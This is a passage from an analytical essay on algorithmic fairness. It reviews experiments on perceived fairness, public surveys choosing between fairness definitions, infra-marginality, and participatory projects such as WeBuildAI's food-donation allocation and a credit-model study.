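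Sham consultation may not work if people see through it. Menke cites a warning by Tyler and two colleagues that people may feel *more* unjustly treated when they can speak but have no influence on the decision. In Menke's own experiment, 104 students in a simulated job appraisal rated the procedure as fairer when their comments seemed likely to count. This fits the 1990 result that speaking early is better than speaking late, but it does not explain why speaking late helped at all. Honesty may be part of the explanation, since the participants who spoke late already knew the goal, whereas people in a sham consultation are led to expect influence and later discover they never had it.

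### Passing and failing

People also judge an automated system differently depending on whether it decides in their favour. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk that the site was testing an algorithm to award its Masters qualification, which gives access to better-paid tasks. Each worker read how the algorithm was built and saw a table of its error rates.

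In one version of the table, the error rate for every group was between 6.2 and 6.5 per cent. In the other, the rate was 2.6 per cent for men and 10.7 per cent for women, and 0.7 per cent for White people but at least 5.8 per cent for every other racial group. The workers then entered their ID and saw a pass or fail result, which the researchers had assigned at random.

The analysis covered 579 workers, who rated the algorithm's fairness on a scale from 1 to 7. Failing lowered the rating by 1.03 points, and seeing the unequal error rates lowered it by 0.40. The table shows the statistical model's predicted ratings for workers who had expected to pass.

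| | Similar error rates | Unequal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Learned they had passed | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Learned they had failed | 3.90 | 3.50 |

The biased algorithm therefore received ratings 0.64 points higher from workers it passed than the even-handed algorithm received from workers it failed, assuming that the effects of failing and of bias are additive.

Even workers who expected to fail rated the algorithm as fairer when it passed them. Self-interest explains this better than a concern for accuracy does. A worker with an excellent record could reasonably rate the algorithm as less fair after failing, because the result is evidence that it makes mistakes. But by the same reasoning, workers who expected to fail should have thought less of an algorithm that passed them.

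Who built the algorithm also affected how much people minded the bias. Wang and colleagues estimated that unequal error rates lowered the rating by about a point when an outside company had built the algorithm, but by less than a tenth of a point when the organisation's own staff had built it. The error rate for women was 10.7 per cent in both cases. The researchers tested ten combinations of this kind, so one or two might look significant by chance, but this result was strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

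Suppose the 200 housing applicants react as these workers did. The 70 who get flats rate the system at 4.93 and the 130 who don't rate it at 3.90, so the average is 4.26. If applicants can't see how the office treats others, the average is the same whether the flats go to those in greatest need or to the mayor's friends. If the city finds another 70 flats, the average rises to 4.62, although the ranking rule has not changed. If the office surveys only its new tenants, as organisations that survey their customers tend to do, the average is 4.93.

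### Rejection by an avatar

Wang and colleagues' workers read their results on a screen, whereas participants in *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) got theirs from a lifelike avatar. People in Britain, Germany and the United States took part in mock interviews for a customer support job. The avatar, which was Black or White and male or female, asked four questions and responded to the answers. It then told every participant, in the same prepared words, that they had not got the job.

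The researchers analysed the answers of 215 participants, who rated the fairness of the outcome on a five-point scale.

| What the avatar and the participant had in common | Average fairness rating |
|---|---|
| Race and sex | 2.92 |
| Sex only | 2.64 |
| Race only | 2.62 |
| Neither | 2.90 |

Participants were also more inclined to think their ethnicity had affected their treatment when the avatar was of another race (2.19 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.82), though on average they tended to doubt it in both cases.

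The dip in the middle of the table is puzzling because, if people simply favoured those who resemble them, participants who had nothing in common with the avatar should have given the lowest rating. Lau and colleagues suggest that people look more closely when the signals are mixed. A pattern this strong would appear about three times in a hundred if likeness made no difference, and the researchers tested several measures, so the result needs repeating before anyone uses it to design an avatar.

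Lau and colleagues measured trust only before they rejected the applicants, and they rejected all of them, so their study cannot show how rejection affects trust or perceived fairness. In the press article *Why even unbiased AI can seem unfair in job interviews*, Nordqvist (2026) nevertheless reports that applicants' trust in the avatars deteriorated if they did not get the job. The experiment with the Masters qualification is better evidence on the effect of rejection, because half of its participants passed.

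The researchers had decided the result before the interview began, but two participants assumed that somebody had weighed their merits. One called the decision "fair given my lack of experience", while the other felt that the rejection was unfair because they had answered well.

### Explaining an unfavourable ruling

Explanations can make people more willing to accept a decision that goes against them. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, describes a study in which researchers at two Dublin universities asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation.

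Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale when they were given an explanation. Their intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who read how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who read how it reached its recommendation. Both figures are above the midpoint of the scale, so the average participant was still slightly inclined to appeal.

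However, an explanation has to give people information to make an algorithm seem fairer. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, some workers read that the organisation published many details of its algorithm online, and others read that it published nothing. On average, the two groups rated the algorithm as about equally fair.

Fewer appeals could help or harm the people in court, depending on who stops appealing. Suppose a court makes 1,000 unfavourable rulings, 100 of them wrong, and every appeal against a wrong ruling succeeds. The figures below are invented.

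| | No explanation | Explanation that reassures everyone | Explanation that reveals mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals against wrong rulings | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Appeals against correct rulings | 450 of 900 | 360 of 900 | 330 of 900 |
| All appeals | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Wrong rulings that stand | 50 | 60 | 30 |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a fifth, but one leaves ten more people with a wrong ruling and the other leaves 20 fewer. Participants in the Dublin study imagined a ruling, which could not be right or wrong without a real case, so we cannot tell from their answers which kind of explanation they had read. To find out which kind it is using, a court would have to check a sample of the rulings that people chose not to appeal.

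### Two ways to be wrong

People can approve of an unfair system or reject a fair one. The table gives an example of each mistake and each correct judgement, using a qualification test like the one on Mechanical Turk. In these examples, the test counts as fair if its error rate is the same for men and women.

| | People judge the test fair | People judge the test unfair |
|---|---|---|
| **The test is fair** | A worker whom it correctly passes sees the equal error rates and approves | A worker whom it correctly fails objects because he wanted to pass |
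| **The test is unfair** | A man who passes approves, although the test makes four times as many mistakes about women | A woman whom it wrongly fails sees the unequal error rates and objects |

Hearings, explanations, a different interviewer and a higher pass rate can each lead people who thought a test was unfair to see it as fair, without changing whether it is fair.

Approving of an unfair system lets the harm continue, and the people best placed to complain may have the least reason to examine it. Rejecting a fair system can also do harm if officials withdraw it and return to something worse. Wang and colleagues mention an algorithm for predicting juvenile delinquency in St Paul, Minnesota, which the authorities dropped after a public outcry about bias against children of colour. The outcry shows that people judged the system unfair, but to find out whether they were right, someone would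 have to examine its predictions and compare them with whatever replaced it.

### What a rise in approval can show

Suppose the housing office starts holding hearings, and the share of applicants who call its ranking fair rises from 40 to 60 per cent. The hearings may have brought out facts that improved the ranking, or they may have made people feel better about the same ranking. Either could produce the same survey result, so the rise by itself doesn't show that outcomes improved.

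The office can find out by comparing the rankings from before and after the hearings. If no applicant's position has changed, the hearings have not changed who gets a flat. If 30 positions have changed, caseworkers who don't know which ranking is which can check those 30 files and judge which order better reflects the applicants' needs. This costs more than a survey, but it tests the claim the mayor would like to make.

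A fall in approval is also hard to interpret. Seeing unequal error rates lowered the workers' ratings by 0.40 points, so an office that publishes these figures may look worse in a survey than an equally flawed office that keeps them secret. A city that rewarded its agencies for high approval would give them a reason to hide their mistakes.

Approval provides some evidence about outcomes when people can see those outcomes. Workers who saw the unequal error rates rated the algorithm lower, even though they had more to gain or lose from their own result.

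### Whether being heard is part of fairness

Defenders of consultation can reply that being heard is valuable in itself and that people may reasonably count it as part of fairness. An applicant who tells her story to an attentive officer gets something that an applicant who receives a form letter does not, and she is not mistaken to rate the process higher for it. The court study offers some support, since feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the link between explanations and trust.

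This reply works for hearings and, to some extent, for explanations, but it is much harder to apply to the other experiments. Few people would say that a rejection becomes fairer because the interviewer shares the applicant's race and sex, or that an algorithm becomes fairer to the person rating it because it decided in that person's favor.

Even with hearings, the reply justifies a higher rating for the procedure, not for the result. But participants in the 1974 experiment rated the *outcome* as fairer after an adversarial trial. Folger, whose work helped to establish the fair process effect, points out that the fairest possible trial can still convict an innocent person. A defendant can be wrongly imprisoned even if the court heard him out.

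The housing office could therefore ask separately whether applicants felt heard and whether the flats went to the right people. People distinguish between the two to some extent. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, report that people's satisfaction with a decision depends more on how fair they find the outcome, while their opinion of the institution depends more on how fair they find the procedure. But Folger notes that people who rate one highly often rate the other highly too. An applicant who liked the hearing may say that the flats went to the right people without knowing who got them, so the office would still have to check the list.

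## Surveys that ask the public to choose between definitions of fairness

The housing office needs a standard of fairness to check whether the flats went to the right people. Srivastava and colleagues would let the public choose between definitions such as demographic parity and equal error rates. They argue that, because algorithms affect people's lives, the most appropriate definition is "the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context". This comes close to the sufficiency claim, although they describe their experiment as a first step.

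### Finding a person's definition in 20 questions

The researchers asked 100 online workers about algorithms that predict crime and another 100 about algorithms that predict skin cancer. The workers picked the more discriminatory of two algorithms instead of naming a definition of fairness. In this invented example of such a pair, each algorithm is right about eight of ten people.

| | Men | Women |
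|---|---|---|
| Really reoffended | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| **Algorithm 1** | | |
| Expected to reoffend | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Wrong predictions | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| **Algorithm 2** | | |
| Expected to reoffend | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Wrong predictions | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Someone who believes in demographic parity will object to Algorithm 1, which predicts that twice as many men as women will reoffend. Someone who wants equal accuracy will object to Algorithm 2, which makes all its mistakes about women.

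The software tested for four definitions of fairness: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates, and equal false discovery rates (the share of positive predictions that are wrong). It started by treating the worker as equally likely to hold any of the four, and allowed for occasional slips in her answers. Suppose believers in demographic parity pick Algorithm 1 70 per cent of the time, and believers in equal accuracy or equal false discovery rates pick it 30 per cent of the time. Believers in equal false negative rates see no difference between the two algorithms, so they pick it half the time. If a worker picks Algorithm 1, the probability that she believes in demographic parity rises from 25 per cent to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5), or 39 per cent. The software then chose the next pair, out of 9,262, to distinguish between the definitions as quickly as possible. In simulations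 this took about 20 questions, whereas random pairs took at least 600.

Demographic parity matched the answers of 80 of the 100 workers in the crime scenario and 73 in the cancer scenario. No other definition matched the answers of more than four. The researchers had predicted that most people would want equal false negative or false positive rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Political views made little difference. In the crime scenario, demographic parity matched the answers of 80 per cent of liberals and 74 per cent of conservatives.

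### Why demographic parity may have won

Demographic parity is the only one of the four definitions that a worker can check without comparing predictions with actual outcomes, so it may have matched the most workers partly because it is easy to check. To test this, the researchers gave 20 workers in each scenario a version that calculated all the disparities for them. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 workers in the crime scenario, but only nine in the cancer scenario. Srivastava and colleagues count both results as support for their finding, although nine out of 20 is not a majority. The drop is uncertain with so few people, but it suggests that some workers judged the cancer algorithms by the simplest comparison available.

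People also favoured a different definition when the task changed. Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants. If one repays 70 per cent of the time and the other 40 per cent, a split in proportion to those rates gives them $31,818 and $18,182. In surveys of 200 and 1,800 Americans, people generally rated the proportional split as fairer than an equal split or giving everything to the better payer. A flat, unlike a loan, cannot be divided, so neither survey shows which definition the housing office's applicants would choose.

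Some people may not hold a single definition of fairness. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants chose fairness measures for a credit model's outcomes, and only six used the same measure for every feature they examined.

In surveys that state a definition and ask for an opinion, people may also misunderstand what they are endorsing. Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, presented demographic parity to 147 people as a rule for decisions such as hiring. They asked nine questions about it, including whether the rule always lets a manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants (it does not). The average score was 6.2. A second survey covered several definitions and 349 people, and those who understood their rule better tended to express more negative views of it. Support for a definition might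 therefore fall as people learn what it requires.

People may also misunderstand without knowing it. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a fairness tool they had designed with human resources specialists. They found a gap between how well people thought they understood the measures and how well they actually understood them. They recommend checking people's understanding before giving them more serious decisions.

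### From what people think to what is right

Srivastava and colleagues call their approach descriptive, meaning that it studies what people believe about morality without saying what they should believe. The finding that 80 workers' choices fitted demographic parity fits that description, but the claim that the public's definition is the most *appropriate* one goes beyond it. In *Where Is the Normative Proof?*, Cooper (2020) objects that this claim assumes that people are good judges of fairness and that they share one idea of it, an objection that would apply even if every respondent understood every definition.

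Cooper's example is affirmative action in the United States, which aims to increase the representation of historically marginalised groups in universities and jobs. Americans have had the policy for decades and still disagree about whether it is fair. This disagreement is good evidence against the second assumption but weaker evidence against the first. Cooper treats affirmative action as fair more or less by definition because it tries to produce fairer outcomes, but a policy with that aim can still be unfair, and opponents say this one is.

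The workers in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment mostly agreed, but they knew only the sex, race, prediction and true outcome of each imaginary person. They had no information about schools, policing or past discrimination, which are what people argue about when they debate affirmative action. They also had nothing to gain or lose. Cooper suggests giving more weight to the community that a model affects most, and that community might answer differently.

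### How advantaged and marginalised respondents differ

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* offers some evidence. In this study, 598 Americans read about an algorithm that recommends job applicants for interviews, and 595 read about one that recommends defendants for release on bail. Some learned nothing about how the algorithm treated different groups. The others read one of three descriptions, which the researchers labelled as follows, although participants did not see the labels:

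- *Affirmative*: among similar people, it favours members of groups that have historically faced discrimination.
- *Discriminatory*: among similar people, it favours members of historically privileged groups.
- *Fair*: it treats similar people alike, whatever their group.

Participants rated the algorithm's fairness from 0 to 6. Opinions of the affirmative algorithm differed by politics in the hiring study and by race in the bail study. The researchers say in their summary that liberals and racial minorities rated affirmative algorithms as positively as fair ones. Their detailed results support a more modest claim, at least for ratings of fairness. The table gives rough estimates from those results, assuming that a third of the bail participants were not White, as in the whole sample.

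| Participants | Affirmative minus discriminatory | Fair minus affirmative |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, most conservative | −0.2 | 1.3 |
| Hiring, most liberal | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Bail, White | −0.2 | 2.3 |
| Bail, not White | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Conservatives in the hiring study and White participants in the bail study thought favouring marginalised groups was about as fair as favouring privileged ones, while liberals and participants of other races saw a clear difference. But all four groups rated equal treatment as the fairest, by more than a point. If these results apply elsewhere, consulting marginalised people would reveal more sympathy for correcting past injustice, but many of them would still prefer a rule that ignores group membership.

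Such a rule can still pass on an injustice, as the housing draw did. The "fair" bail algorithm treated people with similar charges and criminal records alike, even if unequal policing had given one group longer records.

The researchers also asked participants which groups they considered historically marginalised. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to name several groups, including racial minorities. In the bail study, White participants were less likely than others to name racial minorities. The researchers think this helps explain the disagreement, because someone who does not believe a group is disadvantaged will see a preference for it as favouritism. The evidence is only a correlation, and political views could shape both answers. If the explanation is right, the two sides may agree that a model should compensate for disadvantage but disagree about which groups have been disadvantaged.

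### Infra-marginality

People who disagree about causes can also disagree about statistical tests of fairness. When groups differ in their underlying distribution of risk or merit, treating everyone the same way produces unequal rates. Researchers call this problem infra-marginality, after the people who are not close to the margin, the point at which the decision changes. These people count in a group's error rate even when the model applies the same margin to everyone.

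Suppose a court detains everyone whose risk of reoffending is above 50 per cent, and its risk estimates are exactly right. High-risk people have an 80 per cent chance of reoffending if released, and low-risk people have a 10 per cent chance.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, in detention | 40 | 20 |
| Low risk, free | 60 | 80 |
| People who would not reoffend | 62 | 76 |
| Number of these in detention | 8 (13%) | 4 (5%) |

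The court uses one threshold for everybody, but its false positive rate is more than twice as high for group A. To equalise the rates, it would have to detain people in one group at a risk level at which it releases people in the other. Whether that would be fairer depends partly on why the risks differ. Tong and colleagues cite COMPAS data in which police rearrested 21 per cent of Black defendants and 12 per cent of White defendants. Unequal error rates may be an unavoidable result of equal treatment if this gap reflects a difference in behaviour, but if it reflects where police patrol, the court's measure of risk is partly a measure of policing.

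Tong and colleagues used the imaginary cancer detector described earlier to study how people react to such differences. They replaced differences in risk with differences in accuracy because they expected people to understand accuracy more easily. Each participant answered 28 questions, which varied the accuracy of each race's separate model and the amount of training data for each race.

When the separate models for each race were equally accurate, participants preferred a combined system that was equally accurate for both races. When one model was ten points more accurate than the other, they gave the highest average rating to a combined system that kept the gap. They clearly preferred it to a system that gave both races the average accuracy. There is weaker evidence that they preferred it to a system that raised the lower accuracy to match the higher. That preference would also be hard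 to defend, since raising accuracy for one race would not lower it for the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that people may have treated the original figures as a reference point. If so, the ratings partly reflect attachment to the starting position.

The questions about training data bear more directly on causes. Participants had no clear favourite among the three systems when the race with more data also had the more accurate model. That gap may exist only because nobody collected enough data about the other race. When the race with more data had the less accurate model, participants rated the system that kept the gap significantly higher in three of four comparisons. A shortage of data cannot explain a gap in this direction, and cancer may simply be harder to detect in that group. Participants seem to have accepted a disparity more readily when poor data collection did not appear to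 be the cause.

This is indirect evidence, because a clear preference in one set of questions and an unclear one in another does not establish that the two sets differ. The participants were also unusual, since the researchers recruited them through a university computing department, student residences and data science groups, and 52 of the 85 rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. They knew that a model trained on little data tends to perform badly. A member of the public who did not know this might see the same gap and think it natural.

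### Politics, experience and the facts a court may use

Beliefs about causes may also affect which facts people think a model should use. In their later bail survey, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked about eight facts, including the current charge, earlier offences, age and race. On average, very conservative respondents gave ratings about one point higher than very liberal ones on the seven-point scale. The difference was largest for offences the defendant committed as a child.

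People of different political views nevertheless ranked the eight facts in almost the same order. They disagreed about how fair each one was, and a developer who needs a cut-off cannot avoid that disagreement. Suppose the developer uses only facts rated above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The study's estimates imply that a young, very liberal respondent would rate the use of juvenile misdemeanours at 3.4, and an otherwise identical but very conservative respondent would rate it at 5.0. The developer would therefore exclude this fact after surveying people like the first respondent but include it after surveying people like the second.

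Grgić-Hlača and colleagues connect the political difference to earlier research on how Americans explain poverty and crime, in which conservatives tend to emphasise individual responsibility and liberals tend to emphasise social conditions. Other research has found that people think it fairer to use a fact if they believe the defendant had control over it. Someone who thinks a 15-year-old boy chose to steal may therefore be more willing to accept the use of that offence than someone who blames his neighbourhood. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the survey did not measure these beliefs.

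Respondents who had attended a bail hearing also rated the use of juvenile felonies 0.8 points lower than other respondents did, and juvenile misdemeanours 0.7 points lower. They may have seen such records mislead a court, or sympathised with a defendant they knew. Few respondents had attended a hearing, so the size of these differences is uncertain.

Belonging to a group at greater risk did not have the same effect. White respondents rated the use of juvenile felonies as less fair than other respondents did, although young people of colour are more likely to face arrest. The researchers suggest that White respondents may have known about this bias and adjusted their answers. The result could also be chance, since the analysis included 80 such comparisons and about four should look significant even if there were no real differences.

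### The same principle and opposite models

People who share a value can still choose different models. Suppose a university has 100 places and 200 applicants. The 100 applicants from well-funded schools average 70 points on an entrance test, and the 100 from poorly funded schools average 60. A survey asks the public to choose between a model that ranks applicants by score and one that first adds 10 points to the score of every applicant from a poorly funded school.

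Ruth and Omar both answer the survey and believe that places should go to the applicants with the most merit. Ruth thinks the gap in scores reflects ability and effort, so she chooses the first model. Omar thinks bad schooling lowered the second group's scores by ten points, so he chooses the second. Ruth's model ranks an applicant with 68 points from a well-funded school above one with 62 from a poorly funded school, while Omar's ranks them the other way round.

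Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, provide a way to describe this disagreement. They distinguish the *construct space*, which contains the traits that ought to determine a decision, from the *observed space*, which contains the measurements that people actually have. Ability belongs to the first and test scores to the second. Nobody can see ability directly, so anyone who designs a model has to assume something about how the two are related. Friedler and colleagues describe two such assumptions:

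- *What you see is what you get*: the measurements are an accurate guide to the traits.
- *We're all equal*: the groups have similar traits, so a difference between their measurements comes from somewhere else.

Ruth makes the first assumption and Omar the second. Friedler and colleagues show that an algorithm can guarantee similar treatment for people with similar traits only if the first assumption holds, whereas methods for removing differences between groups rely on the second. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) likewise argues that the goals of treating similar individuals alike and treating groups alike conflict mainly because their supporters make different assumptions about how the data arose.

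The same disagreement arises over crime. In the housing draw, the gap in criminal records could reflect unequal policing or a real difference in offending. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that a group's true rate of reoffending is usually impossible to measure, so people have to assume one explanation or the other.

Software that used only Omar's choices might classify him as a believer in demographic parity, but he would abandon it as soon as the schools became equally good. Some of the workers in the crime experiment may have been like him, choosing demographic parity because they distrusted the records of who reoffended. This explanation is less likely for the cancer scenario, where people have less reason to think injustice distorted the diagnoses.

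Suppose that 100 people answer the university's survey, and all of them want to reward merit. Seventy share Ruth's belief about the gap and 30 share Omar's, so the majority chooses the model that ranks by score. The university then compares its students' grades and finds that those from poorly funded schools who scored 60 do as well as those from well-funded schools who scored 70. Omar was right, and the chosen model violates the principle of rewarding merit, which all 100 respondents accept. By following the survey, the university adopted the majority's mistaken belief about the cause of the gap as well as the value that all the respondents share.

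### Which of the two deserves deference

The case for deferring to the public is stronger for values than for beliefs about causes. No expert can prove that university places should be given for merit rather than need, and the people who will live with the rule have a good claim to a say in it. But if 70 people vote that schooling does not affect test scores, that view is no more likely to be true unless the voters know something about schools.

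Some members of the public, such as teachers at poorly funded schools, may know about the relevant causes. A university should treat what they know as evidence and compare it with grades and other records. It should do the same with experts, whose beliefs about causes can also be wrong.

Values cannot always be separated from beliefs. Suppose bad schooling did leave the second group with less knowledge, and the test measures that knowledge accurately. Ruth may still define merit as what a person can do now, while Omar may define it as how far a person has come despite the obstacles. Comparing grades would not settle this, because they no longer disagree about any fact. Beliefs may also follow from political loyalty, which might be why reading about systemic injustice did not change people's views of algorithms. Values can also adapt to unjust conditions, so the public's values need some scrutiny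 too.

A survey can still do more to separate the two. The university could ask each respondent which model would be fair if schooling explained the whole gap, and which would be fair if it explained none of it. Ruth and Omar would give the same two answers. The university would then use evidence, not votes, to decide how much of the gap schooling explained. If the grades suggested that schooling accounted for six of the ten points, both would have a reason to accept a model that added six points.

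Often nobody will have evidence this good. The university could then ask whether it would be worse to add points that applicants did not need or to withhold points that they did. That question is again about values, and people who disagree about schools can still answer it.

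## Projects in which affected people set the rule: food donations and credit ratings

The university in the last example could ignore its survey because it had only asked for opinions. Researchers in Pittsburgh instead built people's answers into an algorithm for deciding who gets donated food. Their project is some of the best evidence that participation can improve outcomes as well as perceptions.

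Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe a year of work with 412 Food Rescue, a charity that passes on surplus food from shops and caterers. Its dispatchers choose which organisation, such as a food pantry or a shelter, gets each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day a dispatcher handled more than 100 donations and often chose whatever was convenient. As a result, 20 per cent of the recipient organisations got 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to the nearest organisation spares volunteers a long drive, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the food may stay there.

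### From pairs of choices to a vote

The researchers ended up with 23 models of how to share out the food. Three represented the charity's employees, eight represented staff of recipient organisations (one of them an animal shelter), six represented volunteers and six represented donors.

1. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary organisations and chose which one should get a donation. The descriptions covered travel time, number of clients, past donations, and the poverty, income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood.
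2. Software estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor. If someone's weights are 3 for poverty and −2 for travel time, both on a scale from 0 to 1, an organisation with values of 0.8 and 0.5 scores 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.5, or 1.4.
3. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and then chose whether the learned model or the written rules should represent them. Ten chose the learned model.
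4. For each donation, every model ranks all the available organisations.
5. A Borda count combines the rankings. With m organisations to choose from, each voter gives m − 1 points to its first choice, m − 2 to its second, and so on down to zero. The organisation with the most points comes top.
6. A dispatcher sees the top 12 organisations and makes the final decision.

The learned models predicted people's choices well but imperfectly. *WeBuildAI* reports that, on 50 new pairs, they correctly predicted about 83 per cent of participants' choices on average, with accuracy for individuals ranging from 56 to 94 per cent.

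The method also affected what people seemed to value. One employee gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, and more to travel time when she compared pairs, because the pairs reminded her of her daily work. She chose the learned model, but the charity could have recorded either set of priorities as her idea of fairness.

All but one participant thought that the weight of a person's vote should depend on their role. The researchers used the average of their suggestions, which gave the charity's staff 46 per cent of the votes, recipient organisations 24 per cent, volunteers 19 per cent and donors 11 per cent. Each of the three employees therefore had about 15 per cent of the votes, and each person from a recipient organisation had 3 per cent.

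The project gave votes to people whom the algorithm affects, but not to those with the most at stake, the people who eat the food. Lee and colleagues explain that these people generally don't know how the food reaches them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff of the recipient organisations represented their interests instead. All but one of the participants were white, and the average household income among those who reported it was $65,700 a year.

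The researchers also left out each organisation's type and address, because these might hint at the clients' race, sex or age and bias the answers. The results therefore don't show how participants would have judged the organisations with those details.

### What happened to the food

Lee and colleagues tested the combined algorithm on records of 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared its choices with those the dispatchers had made.

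| | Dispatchers | Combined algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Poverty rate in clients' neighbourhood (median) | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Household income there (median) | $42,255 | $40,275 |
| Lack of food access, from 0 (normal) to 2 (extremely low) | 1.06 | 1.15 |
| Distance from donor to recipient (median) | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |
| Donations going to the least-served half of organisations | about 5% | about 20% |

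The algorithm sent more food to poorer areas without longer drives. It also spread donations more evenly, but this is weaker evidence of good judgement, because choosing recipients at random spread the food more evenly still. Recipients chosen at random or by the dispatchers had roughly the same poverty rates as the recipient organisations as a whole, so the shift towards poorer areas must have come from the participants' criteria.

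That shift is modest, and it was simulated. The simulation checked whether an organisation was open and took that type of food, but in practice an organisation might also turn the donation down or not answer the phone. Participants also had little conflict to resolve, since they all favoured poorer areas. Lee and colleagues say their method still needs testing where opinions are polarised.

Participants also thought better of the algorithm and the charity because several groups had taken part. One donor called the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers, which is a clear case of the fair process effect. A volunteer accepted that the algorithm was fair because people had built it together, but she trusted the charity less after learning that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access.

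### What the charity uses now

In 2019 the researchers planned to try the system in daily use, but 412 Food Rescue now uses a simpler tool called Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes the tool, which grew out of a partnership with Lee and another researcher. It removes organisations that are closed or can't take the food, then moves others up the list if they are nearby or have not had a donation for a while.

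The description includes no personal models or votes, so the voting system apparently did not stay in use. The tool also leaves out data on food insecurity because they are not available everywhere the platform operates. The new ranking does not include neighbourhood need, which made the participants' algorithm better for poor areas than a random choice.

The simpler tool may still have helped. *People Over Algorithms*, which Ridge wrote on behalf of Food Rescue Hero, reports that donations to the quarter of sites that had received the fewest have doubled since the launch. But some of those sites would probably have gained without the tool. A pantry that usually gets four donations a month but happens to get two will look badly served, and its donations will double when they return to normal. A comparison with similar sites that did not have the tool would show how much of the increase the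 tool caused.

### A sincere vote that leaves the worst-off last

Every participant in Pittsburgh cared about poverty. Suppose that a similar charity asks ten people to vote by ranking four organisations that could receive a shop's food, and all of them vote sincerely. From nearest to furthest, the organisations are a church, a school club, a pantry and a night shelter, and the further away an organisation is, the worse off its clients are. Until now, dispatchers have sent everything to the church. Seven voters care more about short drives and rank the organisations by distance, while the other three rank them by need.

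| | Points from the seven | Points from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 7 × 3 = 21 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 21 |
| School club | 7 × 2 = 14 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 17 |
| Pantry | 7 × 1 = 7 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 13 |
| Night shelter | 7 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 |

The church wins the donation, and if the same models vote on the shop's next 99 donations, the church wins those too and the shelter again gets nothing. All ten people had an equal vote and may well call the result fair. If they do, it meets a participatory fairness criterion.

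A Borda count can protect a minority if the majority partly agrees with it. If the seven of ten voters who preferred the church had ranked the shelter second, the shelter would have received 23 points (7 × 2 + 3 × 3) and beaten the church. Models that use the time since the last donation, as those in Pittsburgh did, could also move a neglected shelter up the list. Both remedies work only if the majority gives some weight to the shelter's claim.

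Averaging people's models instead of counting votes has a similar weakness. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) analyses a proposal to average models for self-driving cars that must choose whom to hit in an unavoidable accident. The paper represents the weights in each person's model as an arrow, and people with similar priorities have arrows that point in similar directions.

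If 70 per cent of voters care only about distance and 30 per cent only about need, the two groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, and the average of all the arrows lies 23 degrees from the majority's. If the options vary equally in every direction, as Feffer and colleagues assume, the minority gets its way in 23/90 of the disputed decisions, or about 26 per cent. When the arrows are 150 degrees apart, so that the groups want nearly opposite things, the figure falls to about 13 per cent. The minority therefore gets its way less often than its 30 per cent share of the vote would suggest, and the gap widens as the disagreement grows.

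Dishonest voting can make this worse. In the same analysis, whenever both groups exaggerate and the result is stable, the majority wins every dispute. Lee and colleagues think manipulation is unlikely in their system, because each model votes on many unpredictable decisions and nobody can easily tell which false answers would help them. That is plausible for one volunteer, but less so for an organised group that always wants shorter drives.

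Choosing one voter at random to decide each donation would give the minority its exact share, so the shelter could expect 30 of the shop's next 100 donations. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) examines other voting rules that aim for proportional results over a series of decisions. But proportional rules allocate donations by the number of voters, not by need, so 30 donations may be too few if the shelter feeds most of the city's hungry people. And if its clients have no vote, as in Pittsburgh, a proportional rule gives their views no weight.

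### Stricter than the experts

When ordinary people set limits on discrimination by a bank's credit model, many were stricter than experts. In *I think this is fair*, 26 participants examined a model, trained on German data, that rates people's credit as good or bad. They decided which features the bank should not discriminate on, how to measure discrimination, and how much of it to allow. The researchers did not tell participants how the model would rate them, so that self-interest would not sway their decisions.

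Experts who use these data usually check for discrimination based on age, gender and foreign worker status. The participants chose six features on average. More than half included whether an applicant had given a telephone number, and one participant called this "just nonsense" as a basis for credit.

None of the participants chose demographic parity, although it had matched most people's choices in Srivastava and colleagues' crime experiment. The most popular measure was counterfactual fairness, which requires the prediction to stay the same when one fact about a person, such as age, is changed. Participants mostly allowed a deviation of less than 6 per cent from a perfectly fair result, whereas experts commonly allow 10 or 20 per cent. Those who wanted equal error rates for foreign workers and others set an average limit of 3.2 per cent.

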